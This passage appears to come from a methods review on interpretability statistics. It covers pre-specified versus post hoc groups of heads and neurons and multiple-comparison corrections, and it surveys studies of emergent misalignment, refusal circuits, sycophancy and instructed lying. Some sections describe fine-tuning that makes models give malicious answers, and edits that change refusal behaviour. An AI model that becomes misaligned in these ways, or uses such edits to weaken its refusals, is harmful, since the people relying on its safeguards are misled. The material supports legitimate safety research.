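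If both groups have larger effects than their random sets, the sizes of their effects matter more than which group has the larger one. The post hoc group should usually have the larger effect because its heads were selected for this behaviour. If the copying heads reduce switching by 8 points in total and the post hoc group reduces it by 10, the named family accounts for most of the effect that the search could find. If the reductions are 8 and 40 points, copying is a minor part of the explanation.

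A named family can also show a clearer effect than a group found by search, because the annotation can contain information that the search can't extract from 300 questions. Suppose each copying head has a real effect as large as the noise in one half of the data, and the other 560 heads have none. The 16 highest measurements in the selection half will include only about three copying heads, because many of the heads with no effect will rank high by chance. On the test half, the copying heads will score 4 standard deviations above chance, and the post hoc group less than 1.

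The most instructive outcome is that the post hoc group, 16 of 576 heads, accounts for far more of the behaviour on held-out data than comparable sets do, while the copying heads don't. The behaviour is then concentrated, but not in the heads the researcher predicted. She has to report both facts and can't describe the result as partial support for her hypothesis.

She can investigate why the prediction failed. If many of the winning heads rank between 17th and 40th on the copying score, her cut-off may have been too strict. If they rank near the bottom, copying probably has little to do with the behaviour. The labels may also be wrong, or backup heads may have hidden the copying heads' effect. Each explanation is a new hypothesis that she must test on new data, because she thought of it after seeing the result.

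If neither group beats its random sets, the positive controls help to show whether the behaviour is diffuse or the test is too weak.

A search can fail even when it follows a published rule. Alam removed the heads that the bias rule selected in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and then asked 80 held-out questions. Alam excluded one case in which the removal damaged the model's output too badly to score. In the remaining cases, removing the selected groups of heads did not reduce the rate of unfair answers.

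### Several groups can produce the same effect

A post hoc group that wins on held-out data may be one of many that would have won. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied this by testing every subset of a chosen group. It built on a demonstration in which researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked a model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the villain. After they removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not change the answer.

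Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps of reasoning. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model first has to identify Simba, the intermediate answer. Yavuz tested three small models from different developers, each on the 10 or 11 questions that it could answer reliably. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same with one random set of 12 neurons per case never had this effect.

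A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, and Yavuz measured them all. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Cases in which the full group changed the answer | Cases with two separate subsets that each did so |
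|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

These separate subsets may not be backups for each other, because the neurons' effects mostly added up. When the right answer was only slightly ahead, many small subsets were enough to overturn it. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls this finding exploratory. The count covers only the 12 chosen neurons, so other sufficient groups may exist elsewhere in the network.

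Two groups that change the same answers can have very different effects on the margin, so whether a group looks unique depends partly on which score is used.

Alam also found similar evidence in larger models, using two versions of the same formula to select heads associated with refusing to choose between two social groups. Each version produced a set of ten heads, and the two sets shared only two or three. Removing the first set made the two models choose on 8 and 13 questions where they had previously declined, and removing the second did so on 8 and 16. Only one question changed from a choice to a refusal.

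A post hoc group that shares no heads with the named family is not evidence against the family. To test how the two are related, the researcher can remove both together. If this has about the same effect as removing either one, they may affect the same step of the computation. If the effect is much larger, they may contribute separately, or each may compensate when the other is removed.

### A group that passed every usual test

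Yavuz also found a convincing-looking group of neurons that was unrelated to the content of the questions. Another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same group lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions, so the result was not an accident of selection.

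Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals, and the margin barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activity on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with an average size of 2.53. The model needed this steady signal to answer in the required format, or perhaps for something more general, but the test gave no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

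In a study of harmful behaviour, a post hoc group could outperform the named family on held-out prompts because it supports answering in general. To check this, the researcher can replace the group's activity with values from harmless prompts in the same format. If the harm does not fall, the group probably supports answering in general. She should apply the same check to the named family, since it may also include heads that every answer needs.

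### Correcting for several families

Suppose a researcher names ten families, tests each one, and gets a lowest p-value of 0.0019, as for the copying heads in the earlier enrichment example. She has to correct for all ten tests, because if no family had a special effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction, which the plan for 576 heads used for its three candidates, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten families, the threshold is 0.05/10, or 0.005, so the result passes. Equivalently, she can multiply the p-value by ten and report 0.019. But if she had tried three cut-offs for each family and kept the best, she would have run 30 tests, and the corrected p-value would be 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

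Studies differ in which tests they group together for correction. Gupta and colleagues corrected for all 13 tests of whether the last stage of training made models more responsive to cues. Responsiveness increased in 12 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction. Alam corrected separately within each model, using the Holm method. This method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It controls the same risk as Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant results.

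A researcher who screens many families may accept a few false findings in exchange for more true ones. She can control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of her findings that are false. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *n* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ 0.05 × *k* / *n*

where *k* is its position. That family and all those before it count as findings. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.0019, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.1. The first five thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so four families pass. Under Bonferroni or Holm, only the first does. If 0.0019 were the only small p-value, that family would pass under all three methods.

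Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first screening, when each finding will be tested again. A claim that a developer will use to monitor or repair a model needs the stricter correction.

The Bonferroni correction is still valid when families overlap, but it can be too strict, because testing two families that share most of their heads is almost the same as running one test twice. The researcher can instead shuffle the measured effects among heads in the same layer, keep the ten lists of heads fixed, and record the smallest of the ten p-values each time. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value is 0.0019 or less. If the ten families overlap so much that they behave like four separate ones, the corrected p-value will be about 0.008, instead of the 0.019 that Bonferroni gives.

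Testing a few families also requires a smaller correction for multiple comparisons than testing every component. With 576 tests, a head needs an effect of about 3.8 standard errors to remain significant after Bonferroni correction, whereas one of ten families needs about 2.6. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note the same advantage for brain studies that search only a region chosen on independent grounds.

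The researcher doesn't need to correct the post hoc group's result for the size of the search, because she finishes searching before she looks at the test half and evaluates only one group there. This holds even though there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> ways to choose 16 heads from 576. If she evaluates five post hoc groups on the test half, she has to correct for five.

### From a discovery to a named family

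A free search can find components that no annotation lists, such as the unlabelled features that proved influential in Geneformer. It can also reveal unexpected connections. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers usually treat their four cue types as separate biases, but they found that all four rely largely on the same heads. Another group, studying how models are persuaded, had already identified heads in two of the same models that match the strongest ones in this search. Noise is unlikely to explain why two searches agree on a few heads out of a thousand.

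Researchers can test a list of heads found by a search on a behaviour that was not used to choose them. Gupta and colleagues found heads using multiple-choice cues, then tested them on conversations in which a model gives a right answer, the user challenges it and the model backs down. Restoring the heads' original activity reversed 75 percent of these retractions in Gemma-2-2b but only 44 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, below the 50 percent pass mark they had set in advance. Random heads reversed at most 3 percent in either model. The heads were a named family for this second behaviour because they had been chosen beforehand, but the test was fairly easy because the two behaviours are closely related. The heads had only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

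The same study followed up an unexpected result with a planned test. The researchers swapped attention patterns between two versions of a model in six middle layers, which moved the effect of a cue most of the way from one version's level to the other's. Swapping some random sets of layers moved it almost as far. The researchers noticed afterwards that these sets all included layer 17, which contains an important head, so they drew 20 new random sets without that layer for each of the two models and set the criterion beforehand. None of the new sets moved the effect by as much as 30 percent.

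Since head numbers do not carry over to a different base model, the next study needs a rule for identifying the heads. The researcher looks at how the post hoc heads behave on harmless text, describes what they have in common and turns the description into a score. She might notice that they attend to whichever option a speaker recommends, and measure this with conversations about restaurants. She first applies the rule to the original model. If it recovers only a few of the heads that the search found, the description leaves out what made them important.

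The score used to choose a named family must not depend on the harmful behaviour itself. Gupta and colleagues labelled some heads as readers because they attended most strongly to the letter of the cued option, but they warn that a head may attend to that letter because the model is about to choose it. In that case, a family chosen by this score would include heads that respond to the sycophantic answer. With a score based on restaurant recommendations, the researcher can choose the family in a new model before asking it any questions from the sycophancy test.

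## What has been found for emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks with deliberately insecure solutions. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone cannot explain it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues later produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

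The rate of misaligned answers varies across question sets and studies. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on a wider set of 48. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned. Presenting the same code as teaching material raised the rate to between 4.5 and 8 percent, whereas in the original study that framing produced less misalignment.

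Emergent misalignment suits a test of pre-specified families because researchers can fine-tune one base model on several harmful datasets, and every copy keeps the base model's layout. For example, head 4 of layer 21 is in the same position in every copy and started from the same weights. Researchers can therefore specify a head in one copy and test it in another without having to match components. They can also replace the head's output with harmless activity from the base model, and use a copy trained on good advice as a control.

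### Three heads on three lists

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran the experiment closest to such a test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three datasets of harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports recommendations, respectively. This model has 36 layers of 16 heads, like the model in the plan for 576 heads. On 168 prompts outside these subjects, an automatic judge rated between 27 and 35 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as misaligned, meaning coherent but harmful.

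The researchers first ran a fine-tuned model on 50 prompts, each paired with one harmful and one harmless answer. At each layer, they took the average difference in activity between the two kinds of answer as a direction. They chose layer 23, where fine-tuning had consistently moved the model's activity towards this direction. Pushing the activity further in that direction increased misaligned answers, for example from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. They did not rank heads by their effect on harmful answers.

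They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this turned the base model's activity at layer 23 towards the direction. They tested only the 368 of 576 heads that come before layer 23. The table lists the top five heads in each model, written as layer.head.

| Fine-tuned on | Five highest-ranked heads |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | 21.4, 21.1, 20.8, 17.3, 18.3 |
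| Financial advice | 21.1, 21.4, 19.13, 18.3, 22.3 |
| Extreme sports | 21.1, 21.4, 18.3, 18.0, 21.3 |

Heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 are on all three lists. Any two of the models also share seven of their ten highest-ranked heads, and the correlations between their full rankings range from 0.46 to 0.60.

If each list of five heads were drawn at random from the 368 heads, the expected number on all three lists would be 368 × (5/368)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.0009. But every listed head is in layers 17 to 22, which contain only 96 heads. Drawing only from those layers raises the expected number to 0.014, and also keeping each list's number of heads in each layer raises it to 0.055. Even then, the chance of three shared heads is only about 1 in 600,000, so the heads' layers do not explain the overlap.

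The same heads might have recurred because the three experiments were similar. Haseeb and Tahir used the same 50 prompts and answer pairs for all three models, so the rankings could share the same errors. The models were also trained with the same random seed. Alternatively, any fine-tuning on advice may change these heads, or their large outputs may always move layer 23. To check this, a researcher could apply the same ranking to the heads of a model fine-tuned on good advice. If heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 ranked highest again, their recurrence would have little to do with harm.

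### Replacing five heads

The ranking measures a change in internal activity. To test the effect on behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's own top five heads with the corresponding output from the base model while the model wrote its answers. They collected 16 answers to each of nine prompts that had not been used to rank the heads. For comparison, they drew ten random sets of five heads for each model, with the same number in each layer as the top five.

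| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Replacing fewer than 1 percent of each model's heads removed about three-quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models, and about two-fifths in the medical model. The models did not become less coherent. In the finance model, for example, coherent answers rose from 118 to 132 out of 144.

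In each of the three models, the selected heads reduced misaligned answers more than any of the ten random sets did. With only ten random sets, however, the lowest possible rank p-value for each model is 1/11, or about 0.09. The three comparisons are not independent, because the lists of selected heads overlap and the models share a base and the same nine prompts. If they were independent, the selected heads would come first in all three models by chance once in 1,331 attempts.

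Haseeb and Tahir also resampled the prompts to estimate how much better the selected heads did than the average random set. The advantage was 42.8 percentage points for the finance model and 31.5 for the sports model, with both intervals far from zero. For the medical model it was 10.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 20.2. These intervals leave out the variation between random sets, and intervals based on only nine prompts tend to be too narrow. The finance and sports intervals would still exclude zero if they were widened somewhat, but the medical interval may not.

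The nine prompts also produced misaligned answers more often than the wider set of 168. For the medical model, the rate was 38.9 percent on the nine prompts and 26.8 percent on the wider set. The heads might matter less on prompts where misalignment is rarer.

Another weakness is that the medical model generated all the answer pairs that defined the directions, which could favour heads that matter for its style of answer. However, the medical model showed no sign of an advantage, since its selected heads had the weakest effect of the three.

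The experiment leaves out the MLPs, although the fine-tuning changed them too. Base-model replacement also undoes changes that a head was only passing on, so the harmful change may have started in the MLPs. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method does not isolate which weight changes are responsible.

### What the heads carry

Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads do the same thing in each model. They scored how strongly each model favoured the harmful answer over the harmless one in nine fixed pairs. Replacing the three heads with the base model's version lowered this preference. They then inserted the heads' output from another harmful model and measured how much of the lost preference came back.

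Finance heads restored all of the effect in the sports model and slightly more than all of it in the medical model. Sports heads did almost the same in the medical and finance models. Medical heads restored 83 percent in the sports model and 59 percent in the finance model. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable. On one of the nine pairs, however, the shared heads had been reducing the preference for the harmful answer in all three models. Transplants that restored this protective effect also counted as successes, so the test shows that the heads have similar effects in the three models, but not that those effects are always harmful.

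It would also be useful to transplant heads from the model trained on good medical advice. If they also restored the preference, the transplants would be carrying something that all advice training produces. Haseeb and Tahir used this model for a different control, replacing its five medical heads with the base model's versions. Its preference barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147, so training on medical advice alone does not make these heads push the model towards harm. The control covered only ten pairs of answers and did not test whether the same heads would rank highest in this model.

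The heads may also have many other functions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six harmless tasks in five models and found that circuits made of heads and whole MLPs were hardly specific to their tasks. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The gap was 5.4 points with a second method, and 27 to 29 points for circuits of individual neurons. Most of the overlap may come from the MLPs, which made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. However, the other three components were heads that appeared to have general roles, and one of these mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

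Haseeb and Tahir checked for general damage with 30 mathematics questions, and replacing the heads changed the score by at most one question. But the replacement came from the base model, which can also do mathematics, so it would have preserved any general function of the heads. To find out what else the heads do, a researcher would have to remove their contribution from the base model and test that model on ordinary tasks.

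### Freezing the medical heads

The five heads in each model are a post hoc group, because Haseeb and Tahir chose them by examining that model's own response to harmful text. They could turn the medical heads into a pre-specified family for the other two models with a small change to the design:

1. Choose the tracing layer and the five heads from the medical model alone. Layer 23 had the largest shift in that model, so the choice of layer would stand.
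2. Deposit the list of heads, the judge's instructions and the prediction that replacing these heads will reduce misaligned answers in the finance and sports models.
3. Collect four answers to each of 100 new prompts from the unaltered model, from the model with the medical heads replaced, and with each of 99 layer-matched random sets replaced. That takes 40,400 answers per model.
4. Count the prediction as confirmed in a model if no more than one of the 99 random sets does as well. This gives a p-value of at most 0.02, below the 0.025 that two tests require.
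5. Run the same comparison with five heads traced in the benign medical model, as a decoy family, and with the finance and sports models' own top five, as post hoc groups.

In the finance model, the frozen list would include heads 20.8 and 17.3 instead of 19.13 and 22.3. If it reduced misaligned answers nearly as much as the finance model's own list, the behaviour would be concentrated in heads that a researcher could have named from the medical model. If it reduced them much less, the two heads specific to finance would account for much of the effect.

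The published lists already show that three of the medical heads rank highly in the other two models, so a test on new fine-tunes with different seeds and subjects would be more convincing. Even if that test clearly succeeded, the family would still lack a description, because Haseeb and Tahir do not establish what heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 do on harmless text. Without that, nobody could use their result to find the corresponding heads in a different base model.

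### Persona features

Several groups have looked for emergent misalignment in sparse autoencoder features. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, then tested each one by *steering* (adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity). Ten of these features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

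The most powerful of the ten features responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice.

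These features were picked post hoc from 2.1 million because they responded to the behaviour. Steering them has a real effect, but the finding that the toxic persona feature perfectly separates misaligned from aligned models is partly circular, because nine of the misaligned models were used to select it. Two other results are better evidence. The feature was more active in models trained on data with only 5 percent bad examples, even though the standard evaluation detected no misalignment in them. It also became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on that evaluation.

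The features' involvement varied between fine-tunes. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. A set of features chosen by studying one kind of bad advice could therefore miss some that matter for another.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. They also compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, which removed changes due to the subject alone. A test of a named family needs this comparison. Only 7 to 27 percent of features changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change.

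This result shows concentration of activity, not of effect on misalignment. Most of the 200 features whose activity increased most had no apparent connection to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular tokens. A feature's rank by change in activity also did not predict how much misalignment steering with it caused. A researcher who used change in activity as a substitute for effect would pick many irrelevant features.

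For each model, Vetter and colleagues then read the feature labels and chose about 30 that mentioned things like jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), manipulation or sarcasm. Of the 126 features chosen this way, 25 caused coherent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same 200. The random features made 0.1 to 0.2 percent of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features. This is close to a competitive test of a family defined by its labels, and the labels clearly helped. The family was still not pre-specified, because they chose it by hand from features that had already changed in misaligned models, and favoured those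 that had changed for several subjects. Some labels, such as "harmful jailbreak persona", also nearly describe the behaviour itself.

The feature that caused the most misalignment was also not always necessary for it. In two of the four models, subtracting that feature failed to repair the fine-tuned models across all three subjects, so a developer who suppressed it could leave the harmful behaviour in place.

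The effect of suppressing features during training may not last either. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised a model for changing a chosen set of features in layer 20 while they trained it on risky financial advice. After two passes through the data, about 32 percent of its answers were still misaligned. Making the model's activity more like the base model's reduced misalignment most when they did it in layers before layer 20, which suggests that much of the behaviour had re-formed in those earlier layers.

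### Traits named before the test

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced by Runjin Chen and colleagues in 2025, come closer to specifying the cause in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a written description of a trait, such as "evil". The method compares the model's average activity when prompts encourage the trait with its average activity when they discourage it, and the vector is the difference. Researchers can fix the vector before training a misaligned fine-tune, because the method doesn't use one.

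According to Nadaf, these vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and steering along them could strengthen or weaken the trait. But undesirable traits tended to rise and fall together, so success with the "evil" vector does not show that evil is the relevant trait. Vectors for other bad traits would be natural decoys. Chen and colleagues also tried penalising changes along a vector during training, but the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

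Nadaf's study is the most complete test of a direction fixed beforehand. Nadaf recorded the activity of an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on the same neutral response under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and one carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in activity had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this for four subject areas, reduced the differences to a small set of directions and saved them before training the harmful models for the test.

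Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7 percent of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the saved directions from the model's activity throughout training, none of the answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the saved directions to the untouched model raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4 percent, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

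This is strong evidence that the chosen directions matter, with two reservations. First, the control used the same number of random directions, but a few random directions carry very little of the model's activity, which has 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf acknowledges not having run a control matched on how much the model uses the directions. Second, Nadaf also extracted directions for writing style and topic by the same method, and removing those during training would be a stricter comparison.

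The other reservation is that the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Its score for giving such advice within the subject fell from 0.902 to zero. It may have lost the ability to play a reckless adviser at all, in which case it had no narrow misbehaviour to generalise from. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by 36 percent, so most of the finished model's misalignment did not depend on them in the same way.

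Nadaf's directions are pre-specified, but they lie in the residual stream, to which every head and MLP contributes, so they are not a family of components.

### Whether a shared direction means shared heads

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad advice converge on one direction for misalignment. Nadaf reports that the directions from different models had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others eliminated 90 percent of the misalignment in one and 78 percent in the other.

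Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. In their Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. They also rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content. In a Qwen model, the directions from the original and rewritten versions had a similarity of only 0.46.

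Removing a direction taken from a different model can increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. Li and colleagues do not report the effect of removing a random direction, so the increase may partly reflect general disruption to the model. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction controls misalignment in every model.

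Models that share a direction may not share the components that produce it, because different contributions to the residual stream can add up to the same total. Suppose two heads in one model each add 1 unit along the harmful direction, and an MLP in another model adds 2. The direction is the same in both models, but they share none of the components that produce it.

A component can also cause misalignment without writing along the misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues trained a minimal add-on that could write in only one direction. According to Nadaf, the add-on made the model misaligned even though its direction had a similarity of 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Later layers must have turned its output into the activity that the models share.

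The reverse inference also fails, because a head can write along many directions. The same head could push towards harmful medical advice in one fine-tune and do something unrelated in another.

The recurring heads that Haseeb and Tahir found therefore add to the evidence from the shared direction, though the two findings are not independent. Haseeb and Tahir ranked heads by how far each one moved the model towards its misalignment direction. If the three models have similar directions, a head that writes strongly along one will tend to rank highly for all three. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it measured misaligned answers instead of movement along the direction.

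All three of their datasets consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found that directions agree. Medical advice rewritten as code would be a harder test for the frozen medical heads, because it keeps the content but changes the format. However, changing the format cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent across the datasets and models that Li and colleagues tried, so the researcher would need more prompts to measure what remains. If replacing the medical heads still reduced the remaining misalignment, the heads would be involved in more than giving bad advice.

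## What has been found for refusal, falsehood, bias and hidden triggers

Researchers have also traced refusal, sycophancy, lying, hallucination, toxicity, social bias and backdoors to small groups of heads or neurons. They chose most of these groups post hoc, for their connection to the behaviour. In a few cases they took components chosen for another reason and tested them on a new behaviour, which is closer to testing a named family. The measured effects range from almost all of a behaviour to none of it.

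### Rows that make a model refuse

Refusing harmful requests is a safeguard, so the harm arises when refusal fails. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model whose removal makes it refuse more. They tested individual rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number in its matrix's output. They estimated how far each row pushed the model towards agreeing to harmful requests and to similar harmless ones, then zeroed the rows with the largest difference between the two.

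In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 1 to 2 percent of the rows raised the refusal rate for hateful and criminal requests to between 82 and 95 percent. The unaltered model had refused 49 percent of the hateful ones. Eswar and colleagues also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, to check whether the particular rows mattered or only their layers.

| Type of request | Refusals with chosen rows zeroed | Refusals with random rows zeroed (average of three sets) |
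|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

With three random sets, the p-value for each type of request cannot be below 0.25. But the chosen rows beat the best random set by at least 42 percentage points for every type, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Eswar and colleagues reported the best of 36 settings for the chosen rows and used the same setting for these random sets, which gave the chosen rows an advantage. In a separate comparison, random rows with their own best setting reached only 5 to 38 percent.

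The edit also damaged the model. For medical and legal requests, it removed about 10 percent of the rows and left the model unable to solve school mathematics problems. For hate and crime, accuracy on those problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. The edited models also refused 57 to 88 percent of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 30 percent before. The chosen rows therefore affect much more than the model's response to harmful requests. Because these rows suppress refusal rather than produce it, the result does not show what share of the model's refusals depends on any set of rows.

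Eswar and colleagues found that two of the three MLP matrices in each layer contain 78 percent of the top-ranked rows, and they describe refusal as concentrated in the MLPs. But those two matrices contain two-thirds of all the model's rows, so their concentration *C* is only about 1.2.

Two of the study's ranking methods shared only 3 to 6 percent of their top rows. Both sets of rows produced refusals, so neither is the only set that can. Another method, which ranks rows by average activity, gave almost the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128 (a correlation of 0.994). The rows it chose moved refusals in the wrong direction, so a ranking's repeatability does not show that it measures the right thing.

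### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) studied how refusals begin by measuring the margin between words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and words that open an agreement, such as "Sure". In Qwen3-4B, they selected 50 of 350,208 MLP neurons (0.014 percent) that pushed the output strongly towards either group of words and responded to small changes in harmful prompts.

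Removing these neurons lowered the margin by 64 percent on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57 percent on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. On 520 harmful requests, removing the neurons changed the form of 80 percent of the answers, most often from a stock refusal to a warning about the harm. The model complied with only three requests, each time with a disclaimer. The warnings persisted even with 500 neurons removed. The model therefore depends on a few neurons for its stock wording but not for its reluctance to help.

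A smaller test in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this. Judging by the first 60 tokens of each answer, the researchers found that 12 of 14 refusals among the 16 original prompts turned into compliance. They may have counted warnings as compliance in such short answers, but the paper does not explain the difference. How much these neurons matter depends heavily on how the judge defines a refusal.

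The effect also varied across 13 models, from a drop of about 60 percent in Qwen3-4B to none in Gemma-2 and Gemma-4. The drop was 39 percent in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Removing the top 50 neurons lowered the margin by 64 percent for refusal and 80 percent for sycophancy. The method also returned 50 high-scoring neurons for each of the other six behaviours, which included factual recall, arithmetic and choice of language, but removing them had no effect, so high scores alone do not show that a behaviour depends on a small circuit.

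Refusal may be several behaviours. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search on prompts about suicide, a third of the top 50 neurons changed, and the most important neuron for refusals in general no longer ranked in the top 500. Eswar and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B that the rows for hate and crime overlapped by 45 percent and those for medical and legal requests by 29 percent, but the rows for hate or crime overlapped with those for medical or legal requests by at most 13 percent. A family named for "refusal" could therefore pass on some kinds of request and fail on others.

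### Sycophancy in small and larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Qwen3.5-2B abandoned its correct answer on 11 of 30 questions, but on none after the researchers removed 20 of its roughly 147,000 MLP neurons.

A second test suggests an explanation for this result other than extreme concentration of sycophancy. When a user opened with a false claim, the unaltered model corrected it on 51.5 percent of 200 questions, and removing ten neurons reduced this to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model doubt a stated claim, whether the claim is the user's or its own. Suppressing them would stop the model from backing down from its own answers, but would cause another kind of sycophancy, in which it leaves users' false claims uncorrected. In Qwen3-4B, a larger model, removing 50 neurons lowered the rate of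 backing down from 60 to 17 percent, so some of the behaviour there depends on other components.

*Gotta Catch them all* found more redundancy. It prompted a Gemma-2 model to be sycophantic out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. For each motive, it found eight directions in the model's activity that distinguished sycophantic from neutral runs. Adding them to neutral runs reproduced 86 percent of the shift for warmth, 98 percent for approval and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. Removing directions found this way from sycophantic runs had at most about 6 percent of the effect of zeroing the entire layer, after allowing for the effect of random directions.

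The study concludes that the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour. That is plausible, but zeroing a whole layer disrupts much more than sycophancy, so 6 percent of that disruption could be more than 6 percent of the sycophancy.

The choice of control can also exaggerate a difference. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compared the attention of the 32 heads whose activity best predicted sycophancy with that of the 32 whose activity predicted it worst. The best heads focused on the later part of the conversation, while the worst attended to all of it more evenly. Because the two groups come from opposite ends of the ranking, this comparison does not show how unusual the best heads are, as a comparison with random heads from the same layers would.

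### Lying on instruction

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in answer to factual questions. They used questions that the model normally answered correctly at least 90 percent of the time and nearly always lied about when told to. They chose attention heads by how much zeroing them reduced the lying. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads (1.2 percent) reduced false answers to about the model's rate of honest mistakes.

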